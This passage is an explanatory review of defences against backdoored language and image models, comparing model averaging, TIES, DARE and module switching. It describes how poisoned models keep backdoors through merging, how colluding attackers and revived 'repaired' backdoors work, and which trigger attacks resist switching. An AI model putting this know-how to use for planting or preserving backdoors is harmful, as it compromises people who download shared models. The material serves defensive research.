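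Two attackers could collude without uploading identical models. If they trained separately on the same poisoned dataset, their models could have different weights but respond to the trigger in the same way. In the worked example, both models would add 8 points to "negative", and so would their average. A defender therefore needs models with independent origins, and independence is hard to check on a public platform. Module switching may work better against collusion because it does not blend the models.

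### Why TIES and DARE can preserve backdoors

Developers designed TIES and DARE to combine models without losing their separate skills, and a backdoor can benefit from the same protection.

Suppose fine-tuning moved one weight by 0.020 in a backdoored model and by 0.001 in its partner. A plain average moves the weight by about 0.010. TIES discards the 0.001 change as too small and averages only the changes that are left. Only the backdoored model's change is left, so the merged model keeps the full 0.020.

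If the partner had instead moved the weight by −0.015, a plain average would nearly cancel the two changes. TIES picks the direction with the larger total, drops the other change and again keeps 0.020. This makes sense when a large change in one model encodes a skill that the other model lacks, but TIES cannot distinguish such a skill from a backdoor.

When DARE randomly deletes 90% of a task vector's entries, it multiplies the rest by ten, so the expected size of each change stays the same. This process may disrupt a backdoor by chance, but on average it does not shrink it.

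When Li and colleagues merged a BadNet model with an InsertSent model on SST-2, both methods left more of the backdoors than plain averaging did:

| ASR after merging | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 56.3% | 88.7% | 57.8% |
| InsertSent | 7.4% | 17.0% | 36.3% |
| Mean | 31.9% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Clean accuracy was about 96% in all three merges.

TIES did worse than averaging in all 30 two-model text merges, which covered ten pairs of models on each of three datasets. DARE had a lower mean ASR than averaging in 14 of the merges and a higher one in the other 16.

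DARE's mean scores can also hide very uneven results. On the AG News dataset, its merge of an InsertSent model and an LWS model had an ASR of 99.6% for InsertSent and 1.2% for LWS, as if nearly all of the merged model had come from one source. As Li and colleagues ran it, DARE needs a search of about 2.5 hours for each new pair of models. The search may cause this imbalance by settling on a merge that relies heavily on one model.

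In earlier tests on BERT by Arora and colleagues, TIES did about as well as averaging, which seems to conflict with these results. Most of the difference is probably because those tests merged six models. When only two models are merged and they change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change, even if it is part of the backdoor. With six models trained for the same task, the combined changes from several others can outweigh the attacker's.

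Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the threshold. In the worked example, averaging six models leaves the trigger with 1.3 points. Even if TIES preserved twice as much of the backdoor, the attack would still fail because the trigger would remain below the threshold.

Other results fit this explanation. TIES also did worse than averaging when Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored model with only one to three partners trained on other datasets. Pawlak and colleagues merged nine clean image models with one that had an ordinary patch backdoor, and the merged model's ASR was between 0.2% and 0.3% under both TIES and plain averaging.

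The number of models doesn't fully explain the difference, however. In Li and colleagues' two-model image merges, TIES often gave results close to those of averaging. For BadNet and WaNet on CIFAR-10, the mean ASR was 11.3% with TIES and 12.2% with averaging. The text experiments also used different networks, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. A test that changed only the number of models would show how much of the difference that number explains.

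### Treating a backdoor as a vector

A backdoored model's task vector mixes the backdoor with everything the model learned about its real task. In October 2025, Pawlak and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two. They fine-tune one clean model and one backdoored model for the same task, and subtract:

b = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The backdoor vector, b, is the backdoored model's weights minus those of a clean fine-tuned model. A task vector is calculated by subtracting the pretrained model's weights instead. Because b also includes chance differences between the two training runs, it does not isolate the backdoor.

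This definition makes the dilution argument more precise. Since the backdoored model equals θ_clean + b, averaging it with n − 1 clean models gives

θ_WAG = (average of n clean models) + b / n

The merged model is an ordinary clean merge with a fraction of the backdoor vector added.

Pawlak and colleagues measured the effect of such fractions in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. They added λb to a clean model for various values of λ, where λ = 0 gives the clean model and λ = 1 the backdoored one. As λ rose, the ASR climbed sharply while clean accuracy hardly changed. Averaging moves the model down the same curve, to λ = 1/n. The steepness of the ASR curve would explain why one more partner can matter so much. The nearly constant clean accuracy would explain why ordinary testing does not reveal how much of the backdoor is left.

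Another way to compare the vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Backdoor vectors from the ordinary patch attack had similarities of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the task vectors of models trained on the same task. Averaging preserves what vectors have in common, so it should preserve the task better than a patch backdoor. The vectors of an attack designed for merging were more alike, with similarities of 0.60 to 0.72.

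Backdoor vectors were no more concentrated in a few weights than task vectors. Both scored about 0.32 to 0.33 on a scale where values near 1 mean that a few entries dominate. A defender therefore cannot expect to find this kind of backdoor by looking for a few unusually large changes.

Adding one backdoor vector can also strengthen a different backdoor, an effect Pawlak and colleagues call backdoor transfer. Transfer was strong between attacks that put the trigger in different corners of the image, and weaker between attacks with different target classes or tasks. The vector for a small trigger also strengthened an attack with a larger trigger more than the other way around.

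Transfer challenges the worked example's assumption that the partners do not respond to the trigger. In Li and colleagues' text results, a backdoor's strength after merging depended on the partner, whereas under that assumption it would be equally weak with any single partner. BadNet's success rate on SST-2 was 39.3% after averaging with a benign model, 56.3% with an InsertSent model, 63.9% with a syntactic one and 74.0% with an LWS one. Across their three text datasets, a partner with a different backdoor left a higher success rate than a benign partner in 31 of 36 comparisons. The backdoors on each dataset shared a target label, so one backdoor may have made the model more likely to give that label to any odd-looking input.

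In one test, they merged two BadNet models with opposite targets, so that one had learned to answer "negative" to the trigger words and the other "positive". The averaged model gave "negative" on 78.0% of the triggered inputs in that attack's test and "positive" on only 2.4% in the other's, although by simple arithmetic the two effects should roughly cancel. The "negative" backdoor was about twice as successful as after merging with a benign model, so a backdoor's share of the average does not always predict how well it will work. Perhaps both models had learned to detect the trigger words, so that this ability survived averaging at full strength, and a small imbalance then decided the answer.

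Backdoor vectors are mainly useful for analysis, because computing one requires a clean counterpart of the backdoored model, which a defender rarely has. Pawlak and colleagues also assume that task vectors add linearly, and they tested only CLIP-type image models. They also use backdoor vectors as a defence, subtracting the vector of a known backdoor to weaken unknown ones.

### Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

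A low ASR means that the trigger now rarely changes the model's answer, but the model may still retain what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored models with five existing pruning or fine-tuning methods, then tried to bring the backdoors back.

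For this they trained each repaired model for five more passes over a set of 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean, and fewer than 1% as many had triggers as in the original attack, which means fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with a 5% poisoning rate. All five repair methods had achieved very low ASRs, but the backdoors returned quickly in all of the models. Two of the best methods, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, regained ASRs of about 82% and 85% on average. Clean models given the same training did not pick up the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept some of it.

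An attacker can also exploit the remaining backdoor without changing the weights. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add faint noise to triggered images, so that a repaired model would respond as if it had received the extra training. The noise raised the ASR of repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean models. Noise designed for one repair method also worked to some extent on models repaired by the others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

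One repair did last, in which Min and colleagues fine-tuned a model on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The model's average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.3% after this repair and only 2.2% after the extra training. A real defender can't do this without knowing the trigger, but the result shows that lasting removal is possible.

To find out why this repair lasted, Min and colleagues blended each repaired model with its backdoored original in different proportions. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR passed 20% by the time the original made up half the blend. For the lasting repair, it stayed at 2% or below at that point and rose only when the original made up more than 80%. The ordinary repairs had left the model too close to the backdoored original. Min and colleagues then designed a fine-tuning method that moves the model further away, using reconstructed triggers in place of the real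 one. Its average ASR in the same CIFAR-10 setting was 2.2%, and 4.6% after the extra training.

Min and colleagues did not test merged models, but there is reason to expect a similar weakness. An average of n models is itself a blend, with 1/n of its weights from the backdoored model and the rest from the partners:

θ_WAG = (1/n) θ_backdoored + (1 − 1/n) θ_partners

where θ_partners is the average of the other models. In the worked example, three models leave the trigger with 2.7 points against a lead of 3, so a little extra training on poisoned data, or another merge with a model that shares the backdoor, could be enough to revive the attack. With many clean partners the margin is wider, and the merged model may be about as hard to corrupt as a clean one. To find out, researchers could give the same few triggered examples to a merge with one backdoored member and to a merge of clean models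 only, and compare how quickly each one learns the attack.

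## Why might swapping modules break a backdoor that averaging only weakens?

Averaging shrinks an attacker's changes but leaves all of them in the merged model, where they can still work together. In module switching, the defender tries to separate them by building a new model that takes each module (one block of weights, such as the query matrix of one attention layer) whole from one of the downloaded models, so neighbouring modules usually come from different models. Li and colleagues proposed the method in April 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

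They hypothesize that a backdoor is a shortcut, a path through several modules that carries the trigger's signal to the output regardless of what the rest of the input means. They argue that different backdoored models form different shortcuts, rarely in the same modules. If so, a module from one model may still react to the trigger, but the next module, taken from another model, has not learned to pass that reaction on.

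The film-review classifier from the earlier made-up example can illustrate this. Call it model A, and suppose again that its trigger adds 8 points to "negative". This time, all 8 points pass through one hidden unit that the pretrained model does not use. The attacker's change to layer one gives the unit a value of 2 when the trigger is present. The change to layer two multiplies that value by 4 and adds the result to "negative". Neither change does anything without the other. The defender now combines A with one partner, which may have its own backdoor with a different trigger but the same target label:

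| Partner | Points A's trigger adds after averaging | Layer one from A, layer two from partner | Layer one from partner, layer two from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor in a different hidden unit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor in the same hidden unit | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Averaging with a clean model halves the backdoor's changes to both layers, so their product falls to a quarter. Switching keeps one change whole and removes the other, so the product is zero. Switching with a backdoored model works just as well if that model's shortcut uses a different hidden unit. If both shortcuts use the same unit, however, A's layer one works with the other model's layer two, and one of the switched models has A's backdoor at full strength.

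### Where backdoors sit in a network

Whether switching works therefore depends on where the backdoors are in the models. An experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) suggests that a backdoor can depend on just a few modules. The researchers ran a backdoored version of Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but replaced the outputs of some modules with those from a clean version.

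Replacing the values from one type of feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 73.3% to 3.3%, about the same as for the clean model. The feed-forward part of a layer, unlike the attention part, processes each word separately. Replacing the values from another type of feed-forward matrix in layers 17 to 20 lowered the ASR to 10.0%. The attention modules mattered much less. However, the experiment covered only one backdoor in one model.

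*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also found that backdoors concentrate in certain layers, but in its experiments the attention modules were important. An attention layer is made up of parallel units called heads, and the researchers removed individual heads' learned preference for some words over others. In the critical layers, doing this to one head lowered the ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

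Both results fit the idea of a shortcut that a defender can cut in a few places. Other findings make it less certain that those places differ between models. *Backdoor Collapse* found that several backdoors in one model converged on shared pathways. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) identified five layers whose internal representations change most. Freezing them during fine-tuning hindered backdoor planting more than freezing other layers did. If these layers depend on the pretrained model and not on the training data, as "data-oblivious" implies, two attackers who start from the same pretrained model may well use the same layers.

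Module switching could still work if two models' backdoor shortcuts pass through the same layer, because the shortcuts can use different hidden units. A more direct test would locate the shortcuts in several separately trained models and count how often they coincide. Attackers can also choose the location, as in layerwise weight poisoning, which deliberately puts a backdoor in the first layers.

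### The proof for a two-layer network

Li and colleagues give a proof for a much simpler network than a language model. It has two layers and only multiplies its input x by one matrix and then another:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

Call the pretrained product S, so S = W₂W₁. Fine-tuning model A adds ΔW₁ᴬ to the first matrix and ΔW₂ᴬ to the second. Multiplying out gives

(W₂ + ΔW₂ᴬ)(W₁ + ΔW₁ᴬ) = W₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ᴬ + ΔW₂ᴬW₁ + ΔW₂ᴬΔW₁ᴬ

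The product W₂W₁ is the pretrained function S. The next two terms each contain one change, so they are called first-order terms. The last term contains both changes and is called second-order. Li and colleagues drop it because they found it to be small, and they treat the two first-order terms together as the backdoor. Their effects on the output are

u_A = W₂ΔW₁ᴬx (the effect of changing layer one)

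v_A = ΔW₂ᴬW₁x (the effect of changing layer two)

Model A therefore outputs Sx + u_A + v_A, and a second model B, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, outputs Sx + u_B + v_B. Switching layers between them gives two new models. Model AB takes layer one from A and layer two from B, and model BA does the reverse.

| Model | Backdoor part of its output |
|---|---|
| A | u_A + v_A |
| B | u_B + v_B |
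| Average | ½(u_A + u_B + v_A + v_B) |
| AB | u_A + v_B |
| BA | u_B + v_A |

To compare the merged models, Li and colleagues measure how far each one's output is from the outputs of A and B. They call this distance the backdoor divergence. Two differences between the source models determine all of the distances:

d₁ = u_B − u_A

d₂ = v_B − v_A

For example, AB and A share u_A, so subtracting one output from the other leaves only v_B − v_A, which is d₂. With ‖d‖ for the length of a vector d, the distances are

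| Merged model | Distance from A | Distance from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ½‖d₁ + d₂‖ | ½‖d₁ + d₂‖ | ‖d₁ + d₂‖ |
| AB | ‖d₂‖ | ‖d₁‖ | ‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ |
| BA | ‖d₁‖ | ‖d₂‖ | ‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ |

The triangle inequality does the rest. One side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together, so

‖d₁ + d₂‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖

This gives Theorem 1, which states that the averaged model's total divergence is at most the mean of the two switched models' totals. Proposition 1 follows because the larger of two numbers is at least their mean, so at least one switched model is at least as far from A and B as the averaged model. The table gives a slightly stronger result, because AB and BA have the same total and so are both at least as far away as the averaged model.

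The size of the advantage depends on the directions of d₁ and d₂. Suppose the output has two numbers:

| d₁ | d₂ | Total divergence, averaging | Total divergence, either switched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.80 |

When the differences are at right angles, averaging follows the diagonal, whose length is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. When they point the same way, switching has no advantage. When they are opposite, they cancel, and the average stays exactly where A and B are.

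### Greater distance does not guarantee a weaker backdoor

A defender wants a low ASR, and being far from A and B is not the same thing. The opposite case in the table shows why. It can arise when A and B have the same backdoor but carry it in different layers. Suppose the trigger adds 0.4 to the score for "negative" in both models, through layer one in A and through layer two in B:

| Model | Effect through layer one | Effect through layer two | Total effect of the trigger |
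|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AB | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although AB and BA are equally far from their sources, AB doubles the original backdoor and BA removes it completely. The example also suggests how switching might help against collusion. Both models here already respond to the trigger in the same way, so averaging them leaves the backdoor unchanged, while BA removes it.

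The trigger's effect in the average, 0.4, is halfway between its effects in AB and BA. This is always true to first order, because

½(u_A + u_B + v_A + v_B) = ½[(u_A + v_B) + (u_B + v_A)]

If the trigger adds 4 points in the averaged model and 1 point in one switched model, it must add 7 in the other. Choosing between AB and BA at random therefore gives the same expected effect as averaging. In this simple network, the benefit comes from choosing the better of the two, and Li and colleagues' full method includes a selection step to do this.

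Their trained networks can show the same pattern. When they combined a BadNet model with an LWS model, one switched model had a mean ASR of 40.4% and the other 72.4%, compared with 62.2% for the averaged model.

The triangle inequality also supports averaging in one respect. Because the average's backdoor part is the mean of those of AB and BA, its length is at most the mean of their lengths:

‖average's part‖ ≤ ½(‖AB's part‖ + ‖BA's part‖)

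Switching tends to move the merged model further from its backdoored sources, while averaging tends to keep it closer to the pretrained function S. Neither distance determines the attack success rate (ASR), which depends on whether the remaining change still pushes triggered inputs towards the attacker's label.

Switching also cannot break a backdoor that sits entirely in one layer. If A and B differ only in layer one, AB is identical to A and BA is identical to B, so the defender has only picked one of the downloaded models.

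### What happens to the model's ordinary behaviour?

A merged model must also remain useful. Li and colleagues define utility loss as the difference between a model's output and that of the pretrained function:

L(x) = f(x) − Sx

For A this is u_A + v_A, and adding up the losses of the switched models gives

L_AB + L_BA = (u_A + v_B) + (u_B + v_A) = L_A + L_B

So switching redistributes the two source models' losses without changing their sum. But the losses are vectors and can cancel, so both switched models can be worse than their sources even though the sum is fixed. For example, if u_A = 1, v_A = −1, u_B = −1 and v_B = 1, neither source model has any loss, but AB is off by 2 and BA by −2. These losses still sum to zero, as the identity requires.

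Such cases seem to be rare, at least in small networks. Li and colleagues measured the loss as a fraction of the length of Sx in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of simulated models. The switched models' loss was on average 0.014 lower than their sources'. In 99% of the comparisons it was at most 0.004 higher, and in the worst case it was 0.031 higher. The simulated backdoors were about a tenth the size of S, so the average improvement was roughly a seventh of the original loss.

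In this setting, though, the loss and the backdoor are the same thing, because the pretrained function contains everything useful and fine-tuning adds only the backdoor. But a real sentiment classifier learns to classify reviews during fine-tuning, and a defender wants to keep that ability.

The formulas give some reason to expect that switching will keep the useful task. If A and B made the same useful changes, so that u_A = u_B and v_A = v_B, then AB and BA both contain those changes in full. A task that both models learned in the same way should therefore survive. A backdoor that both models carry in the same way should survive too, which is why switching modules between two copies of one model achieves nothing.

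### The term that the proof leaves out

The proof drops the second-order term ΔW₂ᴬΔW₁ᴬ, the product of the changes to the two layers. But in the hidden-unit example, that term is the whole backdoor. The pretrained model does not use the unit, so the weights into and out of it start at zero:

| Term | Points added to "negative" |
|---|---|
| Change to layer one, with the pretrained layer two | 2 × 0 = 0 |
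| Change to layer two, with the pretrained layer one | 0 × 4 = 0 |
| Both changes together | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The idea of cutting a shortcut depends on each changed module needing the other, so it applies most directly to the term that the theorem ignores. The theorem concerns changes that each have an effect alone.

Li and colleagues compared the size of the second-order term they left out with that of the first-order part, using the Frobenius norm. This norm measures a matrix's overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In simulated networks with small backdoors, the second-order term was about 3% as large as the first-order part. When they made the backdoor's entries twice as large as those of S, the ratio rose to only 6.3%.

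They also measured the second-order term in RoBERTa-large, using the query and key matrices of each attention layer as the two layers. The term was 3.2% to 3.5% as large as the first-order part in models fine-tuned on film reviews, and 2.4% to 2.8% as large in the averaged and switched models.

These measurements support dropping the term when describing the network's general behavior. The support is weaker for backdoors, because a trigger is a rare input and a matrix with a small norm can still have a large effect on it. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 first-order part whose entries are all 0.01 has a norm of 10. A second-order part whose only nonzero entry is 0.35 has a norm of 0.35, or 3.5% of that. But if this entry links the trigger to the label "negative", its effect is 35 times that of a first-order entry.

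Li and colleagues found no such outliers in their simulated networks, where the entries of the second-order term clustered tightly around zero. But the simulated backdoors were random changes to the whole function, not links between one trigger and one label, so large individual entries were unlikely. The RoBERTa measurement comes from real backdoors, but it covers only one pair of modules in each layer, and a shortcut might run through other pairs.

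Even if second-order effects matter, they would help averaging as well as switching. Averaging with a clean model would reduce a backdoor that needs two changed modules to a quarter of its strength, and one that needs three to an eighth.

### A simulation of 1,000 networks

To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks in two stages. Each network first learned to output Sx, where S is a random matrix shared by all the networks. It then learned to output (S + B)x, where B is that network's own backdoor, another random matrix with entries about a tenth as large as those of S. The researchers combined pairs of networks by averaging and by switching, and compared the results with S, with the pair's two backdoors and with an unrelated backdoor from a third network.

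The fine-tuned networks were close to their own backdoors, the averaged ones were further away, and the switched ones were further still. All of them stayed close to S. The pattern was the same for linear networks and for networks with a nonlinear function (ReLU, tanh or sigmoid) between the layers. This extends the evidence beyond the proof, because the simulated networks include the second-order term and most are nonlinear.

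However, the researchers' measure of closeness puts averaging at a disadvantage because it compares directions and ignores size. They subtracted Sx from a network's output, scaled what was left to length 1, and compared it with the backdoor's output, also scaled to length 1. To first order, averaging a backdoored model with a clean one halves the backdoor's strength but leaves its direction unchanged. Its measured distance from the original backdoor is therefore zero, so the measure misses the main effect of averaging.

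On this scale, 0 means two directions are the same and 1.41 means they are at right angles. If two backdoors are equally strong and at right angles, their average is 0.77 from each of them. A switched model is also 0.77 away if each layer carries half of its model's backdoor, because AB and BA then equal the average. The switched model is 1.00 away if the two layers' effects are equally strong and at right angles to each other. In the simulation, the advantage of switching therefore depends on a network's two layers carrying different parts of its backdoor.

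The random backdoors, unlike real ones, also have no trigger. Each changes the network's output on every input, so there are no clean inputs on which the model behaves normally. The networks do not assign labels either, so they have no attack success rate.

Independent random matrices also produce backdoors that are nearly at right angles to each other in large networks. Real backdoors can be much more alike, particularly when attackers choose the same target label. Pawlak and colleagues found that ordinary patch backdoors in image models partly overlap. Mixing layers from two models helps less when their backdoors are alike.

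A two-layer network can be split in only one place, between its layers. Li and colleagues treat RoBERTa-large as 144 modules, six in each of its 24 layers. Signals can also skip layers through residual connections. Two source models give more than 10⁴³ ways to fill the 144 positions, and the two-layer proof does not show which would break a backdoor.

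## Does module switching beat averaging in experiments?

When merging only two models, module switching usually leaves a weaker backdoor than averaging does. In 30 two-model merges of text classifiers reported by Li and colleagues, switching gave a lower mean attack success rate (ASR) than averaging in 24 and a higher one in six. The overall mean was 37.0% for switching and 44.1% for averaging. But nearly all of the gain came from two of the four attacks. In a smaller set of tests, the gain disappeared when the attackers had poisoned only 1% of the training data, and adding a third model weakened the backdoors far more than switching did.

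### The design of the experiments

Most of the tests used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT. The researchers fine-tuned it on SST-2 (film reviews), AG News (news topics) and MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each dataset they trained one benign model and four backdoored ones, using BadNet, InsertSent, LWS and Hidden-Killer (the syntactic attack), which gave ten possible pairs. They poisoned 20% of the training data for the backdoored models. All four backdoors on a dataset targeted the same label, which was "negative" for SST-2, "sports" for AG News and "neutral" for MNLI.

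Every two-model text merge in the main comparison used the same switching strategy, a table that assigns a source model to each module position. Li and colleagues found the table by evolutionary search, in which a computer repeatedly alters candidate tables and keeps those that score best. The search favours tables in which neighbouring modules come from different models. Swapping the two models in the table gives a second candidate for each pair, and a selection step picks one of the two using 50 clean examples per class. Plain averaging uses no clean examples, so switching used slightly more data.

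For images, Li and colleagues used ViT, a vision model built from the same kinds of modules as RoBERTa, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They also tried the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 5% of the images.

The published ASRs are averages over three random seeds, with no figures for how much the results varied between seeds. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, especially on MNLI, where the test has only 285 triggered examples and one percentage point is about three examples.

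### Two text classifiers

Each cell gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) after averaging, then after switching. If both models have a backdoor, the ASR is the mean of the two attacks' success rates.

| Merged models | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet + InsertSent | 31.9 → 22.0% | 33.7 → 23.7% | 67.7 → 57.4% |
| BadNet + LWS | 62.2 → 40.4% | 64.3 → 57.0% | 52.1 → 50.9% |
| BadNet + Hidden-Killer | 46.4 → 34.1% | 56.7 → 45.9% | 55.2 → 47.3% |
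| InsertSent + LWS | 29.2 → 25.8% | 49.4 → 43.7% | 28.7 → 13.1% |
| InsertSent + Hidden-Killer | 20.5 → 19.4% | 41.8 → 40.2% | 52.5 → 44.6% |
| LWS + Hidden-Killer | 51.1 → 52.9% | 62.7 → 63.8% | 47.2 → 47.0% |
| Benign + BadNet | 39.3 → 12.2% | 47.8 → 43.3% | 65.4 → 46.4% |
| Benign + InsertSent | 5.5 → 4.1% | 23.2 → 18.3% | 56.6 → 16.6% |
| Benign + LWS | 43.3 → 39.0% | 65.6 → 64.1% | 14.0 → 15.7% |
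| Benign + Hidden-Killer | 24.9 → 25.5% | 47.0 → 47.9% | 36.4 → 48.0% |
| Mean | 35.4 → 27.5% | 49.2 → 44.8% | 47.6 → 38.7% |
| Switching better in | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The gains can be large. On AG News, switching modules between a benign model and an InsertSent model cut the attack success rate from 56.6% to 16.6%. The worst loss was also on AG News, where Hidden-Killer's attack success rate rose from 36.4% to 48.0% after switching with a benign model. That test has 5,700 triggered examples, so a small sample does not explain the rise.

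The losses follow a pattern. Switching won all 21 merges that included a BadNet or InsertSent model, and lost six of the nine that included neither. Separating the attacks makes the reason clearer. Each attack appears in 12 merges, four on each dataset:

| Attack | Benign baseline | Averaging | Switching | Merges where switching did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 6.1% | 61.0% | 44.0% | 12 of 12 |
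| InsertSent | 5.1% | 31.8% | 19.5% | 12 of 12 |
| LWS | 13.2% | 46.4% | 44.5% | 9 of 12 |
| Hidden-Killer | 18.2% | 42.1% | 45.3% | 2 of 12 |

Switching works against triggers that insert a fixed string, makes little difference to LWS, and is on average slightly worse than averaging against Hidden-Killer. The mean success rate over two attacks can hide these differences. When Li and colleagues merged BadNet and Hidden-Killer models on MNLI, BadNet's success rate fell from 61.6% to 32.5% while Hidden-Killer's rose from 51.7% to 59.3%. The merge still counts as an improvement because the mean fell.

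The paper doesn't discuss why the attacks differ. A fixed string may need a narrow path through the network, which a module from another model can interrupt, while a grammatical pattern may draw on what every copy of RoBERTa learned about syntax in pretraining. Modules from two such models might then still recognize the pattern together. Nobody has tested this explanation. The difference matters to defenders because LWS and Hidden-Killer are the attacks designed to avoid notice.

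Switching had a lower mean ASR than TIES in all 30 merges and a lower one than DARE in 23. DARE did better in all four AG News merges with a benign model, in one case with an ASR of 7.4% against 48.0% for switching. On SST-2, Z-Defense, which needs the poisoned training data, reduced the ASR to 4.6% for BadNet and 1.8% for InsertSent, both close to the benign baseline. Switching seldom came that close, but Z-Defense left the ASR for LWS at 97.3%.

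Module switching did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text by much. In the 30 merges, the switched model was never more than 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the averaged one.

### Lower poisoning rates

A cautious attacker would probably poison much less than 20% of the data. Li and colleagues repeated three of the SST-2 merges at 10% and 1%:

| Merged models | 20% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
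|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet + InsertSent | 31.9 → 22.0% | 37.9 → 32.3% | 42.8 → 50.9% |
| BadNet + LWS | 62.2 → 40.4% | 65.0 → 55.3% | 45.8 → 43.7% |
| BadNet + Hidden-Killer | 46.4 → 34.1% | 47.4 → 38.9% | 47.7 → 44.6% |

The mean advantage of switching shrinks from 14.7 points to 7.9, and at a 1% poisoning rate switching is a point worse than averaging. The reversal comes from the InsertSent attack, which succeeded 27.2% of the time after averaging and 44.4% after switching. Li and colleagues describe switching as consistently better at every poisoning rate, but their results at 1% contradict this.

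The decline appears in all three pairs, although they are a small sample from one dataset. The main results may therefore overstate how well switching works, because a high poisoning rate seems to be the easier test for it. In the earlier BERT experiments by Arora and colleagues, a high rate was if anything the harder test for averaging.

### Images

On CIFAR-10, averaging two ViT models already cut the attack success rate (ASR) of many backdoors to about 10%, the same as for a clean model in this test, so switching had little room to improve. Compared with averaging, switching had a lower mean ASR in seven of ten merges, the same in two and 0.1 points higher in one. Its overall mean was 13.3%, compared with 18.2% for averaging.

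The biggest improvement was for BadNet merged with PhysicalBA, the patch attack that tolerates changes in position and appearance. The ASR fell from 39.5% to 18.5%. The two attacks had almost the same success rate here under every merging rule, for example 39.5% each after averaging and 72.2% each after DARE. The most likely explanation is that both models had learned the same patch. If so, this was a case of collusion, which would explain why averaging did so badly.

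On TinyImageNet, switching weakened the backdoors further but made the model less accurate:

| Merged models | ASR, averaging | ASR, switching | Clean accuracy, averaging | Clean accuracy, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet + WaNet | 8.6% | 0.4% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| BadNet + BATT | 0.13% | 0.05% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| BadNet + PhysicalBA | 47.2% | 38.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |

The backdoored models had a mean accuracy of 85.8% before merging. Averaging raised accuracy, as it often does for models trained on the same task, but switching mostly did not. A loss of four points means 400 more mistakes on the 10,000 clean test images. A defender who expects few triggered images might reasonably keep the averaged model in the WaNet case, where the backdoor succeeds less than 9% of the time.

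The ResNet results are weak evidence about which method is better, because averaging two of these networks already gave attack success rates of 10% to 12%. Switching changed those rates by less than a percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The results do show that switching can run on convolutional networks, where a module is one convolution and the normalization step that follows it.

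### A third model

The case for switching is strongest when the defender has found only one partner. With three backdoored SST-2 models, each with a different attack, the two methods came out nearly level:

| Merged models | Averaging | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet + InsertSent + LWS | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| BadNet + InsertSent + Hidden-Killer | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| BadNet + LWS + Hidden-Killer | 20.7% | 18.1% |
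| InsertSent + LWS + Hidden-Killer | 15.9% | 15.2% |
| Mean | 14.3% | 13.8% |

The six merges of two backdoored SST-2 models had a mean ASR of 40.2% with averaging and 32.4% with switching. Switching thus lowered ASR by about 8 points, while adding a third model to the average lowered it by about 26. The benign baseline for these attacks is 8.9%, so a plain three-model average is much closer to a clean model than a two-model switch is. Looking for another independent model is therefore probably the better use of time.

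### Models that share a backdoor

An extra model helps averaging only if it does not carry the same backdoor as one already in the merge. Li and colleagues tested collusion by merging four SST-2 models, two with one backdoor and two with another. The extra models were probably copies, since they left the averaging results unchanged. Switching did better than averaging in all three tests:

| Backdoors, two models of each | Averaging | Switching, four models | Switching, one model of each |
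|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet and InsertSent | 31.9% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| BadNet and LWS | 62.2% | 55.7% | 40.4% |
| BadNet and Hidden-Killer | 46.4% | 33.3% | 34.1% |

The last column, from the two-model merges, shows that the extra models barely helped switching in two of the tests and made its result 15 points worse in the LWS test. LWS itself succeeded on 60.3% of triggered reviews after the four-model switch, compared with 50.3% after averaging.

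A likely reason is that the four-model strategy avoids placing neighbouring modules from the same model, but treats every model as a separate source even though two of them are the same. It may therefore put a module from one copy next to a module from the other, which would leave the backdoor's path intact at that point.

If the models really were copies, a defender could have compared the weights, discarded the duplicates and switched between the remaining two. That would not work against separately trained models with the same backdoor, and Li and colleagues don't report testing such models with a shared target label. They also don't report a merge in which one backdoor has a majority, such as two BadNet models and one InsertSent model.

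### Conflicting targets and other architectures

Li and colleagues also merged two models whose backdoors produce opposite answers, "negative" for BadNet and "positive" for InsertSent. Switching lowered the mean ASR from 59.2% to 43.0%. Most of the improvement was again in BadNet, which fell from 47.2% to 20.0%. InsertSent fell only from 71.2% to 65.9%, so its backdoor remained largely intact.

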